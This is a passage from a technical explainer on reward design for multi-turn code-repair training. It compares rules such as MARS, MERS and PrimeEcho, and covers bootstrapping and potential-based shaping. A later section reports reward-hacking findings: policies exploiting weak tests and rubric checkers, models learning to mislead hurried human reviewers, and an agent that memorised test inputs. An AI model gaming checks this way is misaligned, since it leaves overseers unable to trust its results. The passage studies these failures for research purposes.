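| | MERS, γ = 1 | 37.40 (41.87) | 27.87 (34.40) | 0.90 (1.13) |

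With Qwen3-1.7B, MERS produces slightly better first drafts on two of the three benchmarks, which fits the worry. With OLMo-2, MARS is ahead on all three, by eight points on HumanEval. But on HumanEval, the OLMo-2 model trained with MERS scored barely above the untrained model on the first turn and below it after three turns, so the training run may simply have gone badly.

*MURPHY* attributes MARS's better results to the fact that averaging, as in MERS, dilutes rare successes. That can only be part of the reason, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel this dilution. Suppose all eight drafts and their repairs pass no tests, except for one successful repair. Its parent draft scores 1 under MARS and 0.0625 under MERS, but its advantage is +2.65 under both because the other seven drafts score 0.

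The dilution does matter when another draft is correct. The barely fixable draft then gets +1.73 under MARS, the same as the correct one, but −0.21 under MERS. So MERS encourages barely fixable drafts when the model has nothing better and discourages them otherwise, which seems more sensible if first drafts matter.

The MERS scores may not come from the formula above. The workshop version gives the average backup without the divisor, as r + γ × mean of the repairs. Under that rule, a draft that passes half the tests and has repairs averaging 0.75 would score 1.25 when γ is 1, more than a correct draft. The later revision adds the divisor but reports exactly the same scores. If the models trained on the undivided version, the comparison is between two rules that can both reward wrong drafts too much, and it offers little evidence about the safer formula with the divisor.

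The pruning experiments also suggest that the details of the backup had little effect. To save time, one variant keeps only the groups of repairs with the most varied rewards and discards the rest before any credit passes back. A group in which every repair worked has no variance, so it is among the first discarded, and its parent loses the credit. In the small tree above, draft C would fall from 1 to 0 if only one group were kept. Although the most fixable drafts lose the most credit, Qwen3-1.7B's first-turn scores changed little, from 79.67 to 77.43 on HumanEval and from 44.73 to 44.53 on MBPP. The three-turn scores stayed within a point.

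First-turn scores also did not collapse when a third training turn was added, even though the arithmetic might suggest they would. Qwen3-1.7B scored 79.27 on the first turn of HumanEval after three-turn training and 79.67 after two-turn training. A thousand problems may be too few for the model to learn that wrong drafts earn as much reward as right ones.

### Later tests

In Li, Chen and Tang's kernel experiments, MURPHY did about as well as standard GRPO on first attempts, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of passing credit back any better than the original experiments did.

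Liufu and colleagues came closer to running the missing control, but they tested GRPO-MT's rule, not MARS or MERS. They took a model partway through training on repository issues and continued training it in two runs that generated repairs in the same way. In one run, each patch kept its own test result. In the other, every attempt received the final outcome, so a failed patch with a successful repair earned 1.

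| Reward for a failed first patch | First attempt | Within two attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own result | 43.2% | 54.8% | 20.4% |
| The final outcome | 41.4% | 51.8% | 17.7% |

The model trained with shared credit solved nine fewer of the 500 tasks on its first drafts. It also repaired fewer of its failures, although shared credit should favour drafts that are easy to fix. These figures come from one training run of each kind and one round of sampling, so the first-draft gap could easily be due to chance. Still, Liufu and colleagues changed little besides the reward, and they found no benefit from giving credit to the failed patch.

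Shared credit may also be less stable. Both runs penalised invalid tool calls and malformed reasoning. When Liufu and colleagues removed those penalties from the run with shared credit, its success rate in training fell from 76.6% to 2.3% within three steps. They didn't remove them from the other run, which might have collapsed too.

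## How this differs from value bootstrapping

Reinforcement learning often rewards an early action for something that happens later. A chess move that captures nothing can still win the game, and a failed draft can similarly lead to a working program. Much of the credit described in the last two sections is therefore standard practice, but some of it changes what the model is learning to do.

### The value of a failed draft

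A state is everything in the model's context before its next output: the problem, any earlier drafts and the feedback on them. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from there under the current policy. In the earlier median function example, suppose a program that passes gets a reward of 1, the model has one repair turn, and γ = 1. Once the draft has failed, only the repair can still earn a reward, so the value of that state is the probability that the repair works, which is the draft's fixability.

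Before the model writes anything, the value is the expected final accuracy, p + (1 − p)q. With p = 0.40 and q = 0.50, V(s₀) = 0.70. A draft's advantage is how much it raises or lowers this value. A correct draft has an advantage of +0.30, a failed draft that the model would repair half the time has −0.20, and a failed draft that it would repair 90% of the time has +0.20. An algorithm would therefore make that last draft more likely even without a special rule for repairs.

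The true values are unknown, so an actor-critic method trains a second network, the critic, to predict them while the policy (the actor) learns. The critic can learn from the returns that follow each state, or partly from its own predictions for later states. In the simplest version of the second approach, the target for V(s) is

r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for the next turn and s′ is the state that follows. Using a prediction in place of a later reward is called bootstrapping. The difference between the target and the current prediction is the temporal-difference (TD) residual:

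δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic predicts a value of 0.70 before the draft and 0.90 after the draft fails. Then δ = 0 + 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20, and the draft can receive this credit before the model has written a repair.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method for language models, usually blends predictions with observed rewards. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the mix. For a draft with one repair turn, the estimated advantage is

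A₁ = r₁ + γλr₂ + γ(1 − λ)V(s₁) − V(s₀)

where s₁ is the state after the failed draft. At λ = 0, the critic's prediction takes the place of the repair's reward. At λ = 1, V(s₁) drops out and only the observed reward counts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes these two extremes as the one-step TD error and the full Monte Carlo return, "Monte Carlo" meaning an estimate from sampled runs.

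### Credit from sampled repairs

For Kevin, Baronio and colleagues used the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + …, which is one sample of the quantity a critic would learn to predict. Their scheme is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with a discount, and the credit it gives a failed kernel is not a special bonus.

Gehring and colleagues used PPO with a critic, but without bootstrapping. Their critic predicts the return for a whole turn from the conversation up to the start of that turn, and it is trained on the observed return. The advantage is the observed return minus the critic's prediction, and it is the same for every token in the response. A failed program's credit therefore comes from what happened after it, and the critic's prediction serves only as a baseline. When they had the critic predict a value for every token instead, the 8-billion-parameter model's solve rate with up to three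 attempts fell from 17.2% to 13.1% on the validation set and from 16.0% to 13.7% on the test set.

Plain GRPO can produce similar credit without a critic. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that when several runs in a group begin with the same tokens, the update treats each of those tokens as if it had earned the average outcome of the runs that share it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over tokens. If a group contains several repairs of one draft, and each run is scored by its final outcome, the draft is credited with the average outcome of its repairs, which is an estimate of how fixable it is.

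### Noisy samples and wrong predictions

Suppose the model can repair a failed draft half the time, but the critic predicts 0.90. With V(s₀) = 0.70, one-step bootstrapping always estimates the draft's advantage as +0.20, although the true advantage is −0.20. Sampling one repair gives an estimate of +0.30 or −0.70 with equal probability, which is right on average but may be badly off in any single case. Averaging eight independent repairs cuts the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.18, but repeating the critic's prediction eight times doesn't reduce its error.

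*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured such errors in solutions to mathematics problems. For each intermediate step, the researchers sampled 256 continuations to get a close estimate of its true value. The critic's predictions came within 0.05 of this estimate at most 65% of the time, and it often gave high values to states with almost no chance of success. When picking the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. The paper's method replaces the critic with the average outcome of nine sampled continuations, and its estimates were within 0.05 between 70% and 90% of the time. Each training iteration took up to five times as long, but the method reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time.

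These figures come from partial solutions, not failed programs with error messages, so they may not carry over to repair. They do show that a critic can score well on a standard measure and still rank choices badly. This critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9.

Bootstrapping can also make a critic's explained variance misleading. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a critic on targets that included its own earlier predictions. Its explained variance against those targets rose almost to 1 while policy training remained unstable. Training the critic on final rewards made policy training more stable. They also found that an ordinary critic can predict values outside the range of possible rewards. If it gave a failed draft a value of 1.2, the draft would look better than a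 program that already passes. Restricting predictions to the range of possible rewards fixed this.

With these and other changes, Qi and colleagues matched or beat a group-based method while sampling one response per prompt instead of 16 and keeping the total number of responses the same. The weaknesses Kazemnejad and colleagues found therefore come partly from how people train critics.

More samples reduce noise but leave a critic's systematic errors in place. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, express this as an approximate formula for how closely an update points in the ideal direction:

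expected cosine similarity ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of runs in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach. A critic usually lowers ν, but bootstrapping from wrong predictions also lowers c.

Their results fit this account. On mathematics problems, the best PPO variant beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 runs, but GRPO matched or beat every variant with batches of 1,024 or more. They also trained agents on terminal tasks with up to 64 turns and one reward at the end, which is closer to repeated repair. PPO led on these tasks by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. One PPO run matched a GRPO run that used nearly four times as much computation (91 against 342 GPU-hours). The terminal results come from one training run per setting.

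The answer also depends on the task. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that PPO succeeded more often than GRPO on the puzzle game Sokoban (31.4% against 15.6%) but was slightly behind in mathematics (37.3% against 37.9%). Switching between the critic and the group average according to explained variance did better than PPO and GRPO on both tasks.

### The best repair is a different goal

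A critic and a sampled return both estimate the expected result. MARS, the *MURPHY* rule that gives a draft the score of its best repair, instead estimates the chance that at least one of several repairs works. *MURPHY* defends this in an appendix, arguing that a failed program is useful if its feedback makes even one later success possible. That is the right goal for someone who will run eight repairs and keep one that passes. But the experiments test the model on a single chain of attempts, with only one repair per failure.

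The two goals can favour different models. Suppose one model writes a correct program half the time and an unfixable one otherwise. Another never writes a correct draft, but each draft has a 30% chance of being repaired.

| Model | Right first time | Right after one repair turn | Expected draft reward under MARS, eight repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or hopeless | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Always wrong, 30% fixable | 0% | 30% | 0.94 |

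A standard actor-critic method with an accurate critic would prefer the first model, and MARS strongly prefers the second.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also uses maxima, but it takes them over expected returns. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes policies that choose the action with the highest expected return according to a critic. The model can act on that maximum by taking the action. MARS takes the maximum over results already observed, including lucky ones that a model with one repair turn can't deliberately reproduce.

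MERS, which averages the repairs, is closer to an expected return, but its divisor also changes the goal. With two turns, γ = 1 and rewards of 0 or 1, a failed draft earns half its fixability on average, so training favours a high p + (1 − p)q/2 instead of high final accuracy. The policies with p = 0.40, q = 0.50 and p = 0.25, q = 0.60 have the same final accuracy, but the first scores 0.55 and the second 0.475. The divisor also grows with the number of turns. If every repair of a failed first draft works, the draft earns 0.5 in two-turn training but 0.33 in three-turn training.

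*MURPHY* acknowledges that the divisor may depend on the tree sampled during training, and that MERS is therefore not guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate. Averaging reduces noise for a given set of repairs, but the result does not necessarily estimate the value function.

### Whose repairs count

A value function is defined for a particular policy. A critic trained on one model's repairs predicts how well that model repairs, and estimates from sampled repairs have the same limitation. The credit still measures the right thing if the repairer stays the same after training, even when that repairer is a separate model. If users switch to another repairer, an estimate that was accurate for the old one can be poor for the new one.

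Gehring and colleagues trained a separate model to turn failed programs into correct ones, then paired it with a model that had learned only from single attempts. The pair solved 12.6% of test problems, compared with 10.9% for the single-attempt model alone and 16.0% for one model trained to do both jobs. The success of repair therefore depends on which model does the repair and how it was trained. The comparison doesn't show that a shared model is always better, because they trained the separate repairer on examples and not with reinforcement learning.

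Even with one model, fixability changes during training. As the model gets better at repair, the same wrong draft becomes more valuable, so a critic trained on earlier repairs will underrate it.

### A bonus that cancels out

A designer may still want to reward fixability directly, for instance to give the model a signal before any repair succeeds. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. It requires a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Each turn earns the bonus

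γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ could be an estimate of fixability. With a draft and one repair, the bonuses are

- for the draft: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- for the repair: γΦ(end) − Φ(s₁)

The draft's return counts the repair's bonus after multiplying it by γ, so the total is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(end) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

The fixability term γΦ(s₁) cancels. If Φ is 0 whenever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on the problem and not on what the model writes, so it can't make one draft score higher than another. A draft that passes on the first try ends the episode and gets the same −Φ(s₀).

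For example, let γ = 1, Φ(s₀) = 0.5 and Φ(s₁) = 0.8:

| Outcome | Task reward | Draft's bonus | Repair's bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at once | 1 | −0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| Wrong, then repaired | 1 | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and not repaired | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

Every total is 0.5 below the task reward. If the designer added 0.3 for a fixable draft and never subtracted it later, a wrong draft that was then repaired would total 1.3, while a correct draft would total 1. Even if repair worked only 80% of the time, the wrong draft would average 1.1.

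The cancellation fails if each turn learns only from its own reward, because the repair's deduction is then not counted against the draft, which keeps its +0.3. It also fails if the bonus and the return use different discounts. If the bonus uses γ = 1 but the return uses γ = 0.4, then 0.6Φ(s₁) is left over, which here is a reward of 0.48 for being fixable.

The formula closely resembles the TD residual, δ. If Φ is the critic's value function, the draft's reward plus its bonus is r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀), which equals δ. At λ = 1, the next residual cancels V(s₁), so a wrong prediction of fixability does no lasting harm. At λ = 0, that correction never reaches the draft. Wiewiora (2003) proved a related result for learners that store a value for each action: adding potential-based bonuses leads to the same updates as starting with value estimates based on the potential. Experience can then correct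 those estimates.

Other bonuses lack this guarantee. An agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal once learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded for moving closer but not penalised for moving away. A model could similarly break a program to collect a bonus for fixing it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that, without further knowledge of the task, any bonus that isn't potential-based may lead to a worse policy, though not necessarily in every task. The online notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof relies on an assumption about which transitions between states are possible, and that later work extended the method to potentials that change over time. The extension matters here because an estimate of fixability would normally change as the model learns.

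### Accurate credit for which goal?

Better critics, more samples and bonuses that cancel out all help training find the policy with the highest return, but they can't show whether that return matches what users want. Even a perfect critic would give the two policies from the MERS example the same value, 0.70, although one gets 40% of its first drafts right and the other 25%.

Suppose that a repair follows a failed draft in a fraction w of cases, and that people otherwise use the draft as it is. The overall success rate is then

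p + w(1 − p)q

This is also the expected discounted return when γ = w. If half of all failed drafts get a repair turn, γ = 0.5 balances drafting and repair correctly, and the two policies score 0.55 and 0.475. In this simple case, the discount reflects how often people have the model repair a failed draft. γ = 1 is correct only if every failure gets a repair and the extra turn has no downside.

Training for final accuracy doesn't have to make drafts worse, though. Gehring and colleagues also trained models on single attempts, and these are a better comparison than the untrained models in the first section. The scores below come from tests without feedback, in which the model wrote three independent programs and submitted one.

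| Model | Training | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| | single attempts | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| | up to three turns | 16.2% | 9.5% |
| 70B | none | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| | single attempts | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| | up to three turns | 25.8% | 30.3% |

The smaller model's test score fell about as much after single-attempt training as after training with repairs, so repair credit probably didn't cause the drop. On the validation set, training with repairs helped the smaller model far more than single-attempt training did, but Gehring and colleagues also used that set to choose which version of each model to keep. For the larger model, single-attempt training scored higher on one set and lower on the other. Both gaps were about three points, or three to five problems, because the validation set has only 117 problems and the test set 165.

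## When a wrong but fixable draft pays better

With rewards of 0 or 1 and a discount factor no greater than 1, a wrong draft can't receive more reward than a correct one. However, a drafting style that produces more wrong drafts can receive more reward on average if repair turns fix enough of them.

### Two ways of drafting

Suppose a model can solve programming problems in two styles. In the careful style, it reasons at length and writes one dense program. About 60% of these drafts are correct, but the rest have subtle errors, and a repair turn fixes only 20% of them. In the fixable style, it quickly writes several short functions. Only 40% of these drafts are correct, but a repair turn fixes 90% of the rest.

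The table shows what an average draft in each style earns if a correct draft ends the episode and a failed one gets a repair turn.

| Reward | Careful (p = 0.6, q = 0.2) | Fixable (p = 0.4, q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the draft only | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Average repair (MERS, γ = 1) | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Final outcome (γ = 1) | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Best of eight repairs (MARS) | 0.93 | 1.00 |

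Under the discounted sum, a draft's expected return is p + γ(1 − p)q. This gives 0.6 + 0.08γ for the careful style and 0.4 + 0.54γ for the fixable one, which are equal at γ = 0.2 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.43. Training pushes the model towards careful drafts below this value of γ and towards fixable ones above it.

The threshold also depends on when the episode stops. If the model always takes a second turn and can submit a correct program again, the return becomes p + γ × final accuracy, and the threshold rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.77. Stopping at the first success saves computation but removes the reward that a correct draft would earn on the next turn.

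The fixable style comes out ahead under MERS, which is more surprising because this rule from *MURPHY* halves the credit for repairs. A failed draft earns an average of 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.45 in the fixable style and 0.1 in the careful style. Across all drafts, the fixable style averages 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.67 and the careful style averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. With γ = 0.9, which *MURPHY* also tested, the lead shrinks to less than 0.01. So although MERS scores every wrong draft below every correct one, it can still give the less accurate style a higher average reward.

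The fixable style gives people more working programs if they run a repair turn after more than 43% of failures, so favouring it isn't necessarily a mistake. The example also assumes that the model has to trade correctness against fixability, but that trade-off may be uncommon. In the *Dr. Kernel* experiments, credit for later versions also improved the first drafts.

### Less reason to be right

Repair can weaken the incentive to write correct drafts even when no style is more fixable than another. Suppose two styles have first-draft accuracies p₁ and p₂ but the same repair rate q. The return p + γ(1 − p)q can be rewritten as γq + p(1 − γq), so the difference between the two styles is

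(p₁ − p₂)(1 − γq)

For styles that are right 60% and 40% of the time, the more accurate one has this advantage:

| Repair rate q | γ = 0.4 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0 |

Nothing here rewards an error, but being wrong costs less as repair improves.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes up for little of the loss. If q = 0.9, γ = 1 and the model uses both styles equally, 95% of runs succeed. About two in three groups of eight then contain only successes, so the model learns nothing from them. Averaged over all groups, the push towards the more accurate style is about an eighth of what it would be without repair.

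Other incentives can then outweigh correctness. If accurate drafts require longer reasoning and the reward deducts 0.05 for the extra length, the model should still write them when q = 0.5, but not when q = 0.9. Measuring this effect would require training runs that differ only in the repairer's skill.

### If every draft can be fixed

In building μCode, Jain and colleagues argued that code generation is "one-step recoverable", meaning that a correct program can follow any failed attempt in a single turn. Whether a program is correct depends only on the problem, so an ideal model could ignore its failed attempts and write the right program next. If R(x, y) is the reward for program y on problem x, they write the value of submitting y as

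Q*(s, y) = R(x, y)

and the value of the state s as the highest reward that any program could earn. A bad attempt therefore loses at most 1, and the loss doesn't carry over to later turns.

This removes the need to pass rewards between turns. The method samples attempts from the model, trains a second model to score programs, and picks the highest-scoring program for each problem. The first model then learns to write that program at every turn, whatever it tried before.

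Their formal condition for one-step recoverability is that an action's advantage under the optimal policy is at most 1. Every task meets this condition, because no action can beat the optimal policy, so the advantage is never above 0. *COBALT* gives a more useful version, which also requires the advantage to be at least −1.

An ideal repairer has q = 1 for every draft. Fixability then can't distinguish a near miss from gibberish, so there is no reason to reward it. The difference between the two styles above shrinks to (p₁ − p₂)(1 − γ), which is zero at γ = 1. Training each turn on its own test result, as *COBALT* does, keeps the full difference of p₁ − p₂. If one-step recoverability holds, it is therefore a good argument against fixability credit.

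The claim that earlier attempts matter little holds only loosely for real models. The model that Liufu and colleagues trained was only slightly better at repairing its failures than at starting over, which supports the claim, but it succeeded less than a fifth of the time either way.

*COBALT* acknowledges that a real model differs from an ideal one. To bring its training data closer to the theory, it keeps only runs in which at least one program was correct. Even on contexts from such runs, the trained model's next program had a hidden-test pass rate of only 25%. *COBALT* also lists situations that one more turn may not fix, such as misleading feedback or a basic misunderstanding of the problem.

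Results also vary widely between problems. *COBALT* training raised accuracy from 2.1% to 7.9% on problems where fewer than a quarter of the sampled runs ever produced a correct program, and from 87.4% to 92.6% on problems where more than three-quarters did. These figures don't show how much fixability differs between drafts for the same problem, partly because a run also counts as successful if its first program was correct.

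Jain and colleagues suggest that some wrong programs make better drafts than others. When all of a turn's candidate programs fail, they use a scoring model to pick the most promising one, which they expect to produce more relevant feedback. Using the scoring model with the public tests, instead of the tests alone, raised the smaller μCode model's accuracy from 39.0% to 41.7% on HumanEval and from 49.8% to 50.7% on MBPP. But the scoring model is also used to choose between programs that pass, so better wrong drafts may explain only part of the gain.

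### Errors that tests can see

The median function from the opening example is fixable because a test exposes its error. If the visible tests used only odd-length lists, the program would pass and nobody would repair it. Whether training encourages such plausible errors depends on which tests determine the reward.

| First draft | Weak tests for feedback and reward | Weak tests for feedback, strong tests for reward |
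|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Visibly broken | γq | γq |
| Plausible but wrong | 1 | 0 |

In this setup, an episode ends once a program passes the visible tests. If those tests are weak and the reward relies on equally weak ones, a wrong program that passes earns as much as a correct one, and usually more than a program that visibly fails. The visible failure earns more than the hidden error when strong hidden tests set the reward, because it gets a repair turn. In that case, rewarding fixability encourages a model to make errors that people can notice, which helps anyone whose own tests are weak.

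*MURPHY* takes both error messages and rewards from the same test suite during training, so plausible errors that the suite misses still get rewarded. Gehring et al. and Jain et al. use separate private tests for the final score. *COBALT* also uses hidden tests for the reward, but it continues after the visible tests pass. It tells the model that they passed and asks it to look for cases they might miss, so the model can still repair a plausible error.

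Weak tests don't always make a model worse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on single attempts at 250 MBPP problems. Some runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and others used about a hundred generated ones. The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that the larger suite rejected, and 47.6% of these had real bugs. But the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and the share of programs rewarded only by the original tests didn't grow over 400 training steps. On new problems, using the larger suite instead improved accuracy by only 0.20 points.

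The problem grew when the checker was a weak model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions while another model checked each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models then reviewed the criteria that the checker newly marked as met for each new version of the model. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the share that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak checker often gave credit for a criterion when the answer met only part of it.

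One explanation for the different results is that some checker errors are easier to learn from. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, notes that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) add that the number of problems sharing the error also matters. They trained a tiny model to multiply single digits, using a checker that accepted one wrong answer for each problem. When each problem had a different wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, with wide variation between runs. Tripling the learning rate made this share rise by 60 percentage points.

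In their account, problems where a wrong answer passes make the model more likely to give that answer on every problem, and problems where it fails make the model less likely to. A gap in one problem's tests would therefore matter less than a judge that accepts incomplete answers on every problem. This fits the results from MBPP and the medical questions, although neither experiment tested the explanation. Fixability credit could further reinforce an error that passes on many problems, because when a wrong repair passes the checker, the draft before it also earns credit.

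The evidence on human checkers is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded a coding model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate a hurried reviewer. They gave programming students ten minutes to judge each program. The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards. The later wrong programs were also more complex and had fewer helper functions, which would make them harder for a person to repair.

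But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the study's code that they say made the training unrealistic and prone to exploitation (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. The 18-point increase is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does.

Repair can also turn visible errors into plausible ones. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 systems, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could revise their code using visible tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code's hidden-test scores were 43 to 48 points lower. More revision steps didn't reliably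 close the gap, and sometimes widened it. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but much of it may come from agents trying and failing to make the parts work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to show that a model exploited the tests. The distinction matters less for repair credit, because a reward based on the visible tests would credit the earlier drafts in both cases. The agents in *SpecBench* weren't learning from their scores, though, so the experiment doesn't show that training would widen the gap.

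### When the repairer changes

The fixable style depends heavily on the repair turn. Without one, its success rate falls from 94% to 40%, while the careful style's falls only from 68% to 60%. The careful style also does better if the repairer's success rates on both styles drop below about 43% of their former levels. For fixable drafts, that means a drop from 0.9 to below 0.39.

A different problem arises when no reliable checker stops the repairer from changing correct drafts. Let f be the share of wrong drafts that it fixes and d the share of correct drafts that it breaks. Final accuracy is then

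p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Damage to correct drafts hurts the careful style more because it has more of them. With f = 0.2, its repair turn breaks more drafts than it fixes once d exceeds about 13%. The fixable style, with f = 0.9, gains from repair at any value of d.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, turned this trade-off into a rule for when to attempt a repair. If m is the share of the required facts that a draft gets wrong or leaves out, the expected gain from repair is

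G(m) = mf − (1 − m)d

Here f and d refer to required facts and not whole drafts. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even point

m* = d / (f + d)

Repair improves a draft on average only if m, the share of the draft that is wrong, is above the break-even point m*. For a repairer that fixes 20% of errors and breaks 10% of correct content, m* is 0.33, so a draft that is 70% right (m = 0.30) is better left alone.

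Guo and colleagues tested this with three open models on three sets of questions about company finances. Asking a model to check and revise its answer recovered 8.1% of the missing facts but damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. They then built a system that estimates how much of the draft is wrong and leaves it unchanged if the estimate is below the threshold m*. Otherwise, the system points the model to a likely error and restricts what it may edit. This recovered 14.6% of the missing facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones, but used 56% more tokens than simple checking.

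The break-even point was 0.401 on the FinRank questions, 0.436 on Fin-RATE and 0.543 on FinQA. On FinQA, repairing every answer would have damaged 8.1% of the correct facts and recovered only 6.8% of the missing ones. Selective repair satisfied 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points more of the requirements than repairing every answer. The restrictions on editing probably also mattered. In one FinRank experiment, accuracy fell from 35.6% to 27.4% when the repairer could rewrite the whole answer, a difference of only 11 questions out of 135.

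The rule also helps explain why revising their own answers helps models on some tasks and not on others. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked models to reconsider their answers without outside feedback. On logic puzzles where a model can easily check a solution, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without breaking any correct answers. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it fixed about 20% of its wrong answers but broke 38% of its correct ones, which puts the break-even error rate at 66%. The model's initial error rate was 65%, just below that threshold, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 35.0% to 34.5%.

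A repairer may also break correct drafts because it lacks the information to judge them. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), models that revised their own speech transcripts without the audio introduced errors into 12.8% to 31.9% of the correct ones, depending on the dataset. One model changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the audio, they broke 1.0% to 2.6% of correct transcripts, but also fixed slightly fewer errors.

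Wrong feedback can have the same effect. *COBALT* swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests on each of 184 programming problems, so that correct programs appeared to fail. Its trained Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 47.0% on the first program to 41.4% after eight revisions, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost accuracy. With examples of wrong test results added to its training data, the Qwen3 model instead gained 2.8 points over the eight revisions, reaching 50.5%. But this version did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, where the feedback was correct, perhaps because it acted on feedback too rarely.

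## Keeping the reward tied to the first draft

One way to stop repair credit from favouring weak drafts is to base most of the reward on the draft's own score. Cheng and colleagues at the chip maker Moore Threads used such a rule, called PrimeEcho, to train their kernel-writing model MusaCoder. They wanted the model to learn from repair turns, but expected people to use mainly its first attempt and judge it by that.

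### The PrimeEcho formula

For each task, the model writes eight drafts, and each failed draft gets up to two repair turns. A trajectory ends as soon as one of its kernels passes. If s₁ is the first kernel's score and s* is the highest score over all turns, the trajectory earns

R = αs₁ + (1 − α)s* + bonus for early success

Without the bonus, setting α to 1 would ignore repairs, and setting it to 0 would give every draft the best result. Cheng and colleagues used α = 0.75.

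With scores of 0 or 1, one repair turn and no bonus, the average reward is p + (1 − α)(1 − p)q, where p is the chance that the first draft is right, q is the chance that a wrong draft gets repaired, and α is the weight on the first draft's score. This comes to 0.68 − 0.08α for the careful style (60% right, 20% of failures repaired) and 0.94 − 0.54α for the fixable style (40% right, 90% repaired). The careful style gets the higher reward once α exceeds about 0.57 (0.26 ÷ 0.46). At α = 0.75, the careful style averages 0.62 and the fixable style 0.535.

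In this simple case, PrimeEcho is the same as a discounted sum with γ = 1 − α, so α = 0.75 corresponds to γ = 0.25, which is stricter than Kevin's γ = 0.4. The two rules differ once there is a third turn. If only the second repair worked, a discounted sum with γ = 0.25 would give the draft 0.06, while PrimeEcho would still give it 0.25.

The early-success bonus separates those cases by adding β₁ for success on the first turn, a smaller β₂ for the second, and nothing for the third. But it can also help the fixable style, which succeeds on the second turn much more often. In the example, that style earns the larger average bonus whenever β₂ is more than about 43% of β₁, which the formula allows, since it only requires β₂ to be smaller than β₁. If the two were nearly equal, a bonus above about 0.33 would put the fixable style ahead again.

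MusaCoder's scoring also makes it hard for a broken draft to get more reward than a correct one by leading to a fast kernel. A kernel scores −1 if it doesn't compile, crashes, fails every test or uses forbidden PyTorch operations. One that passes only some tests scores between −0.5 and 0, and a correct one scores at least 1, plus a capped bonus for speed. A draft that scores −1 and leads to a kernel scoring 1 receives a reward of −0.5. It would have to lead to a kernel scoring above 7 to receive more than a correct draft that runs at PyTorch's speed.

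GRPO then compares these rewards within the group. Suppose two of eight drafts are right, three are wrong but repaired, and three are never repaired:

| First draft | Reward, α = 0.75 | Advantage, α = 0.75 | Advantage, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at once | 1 | +1.67 | +0.77 |
| Wrong, then repaired | −0.5 | −0.24 | +0.77 |
| Never repaired | −1 | −0.87 | −1.29 |

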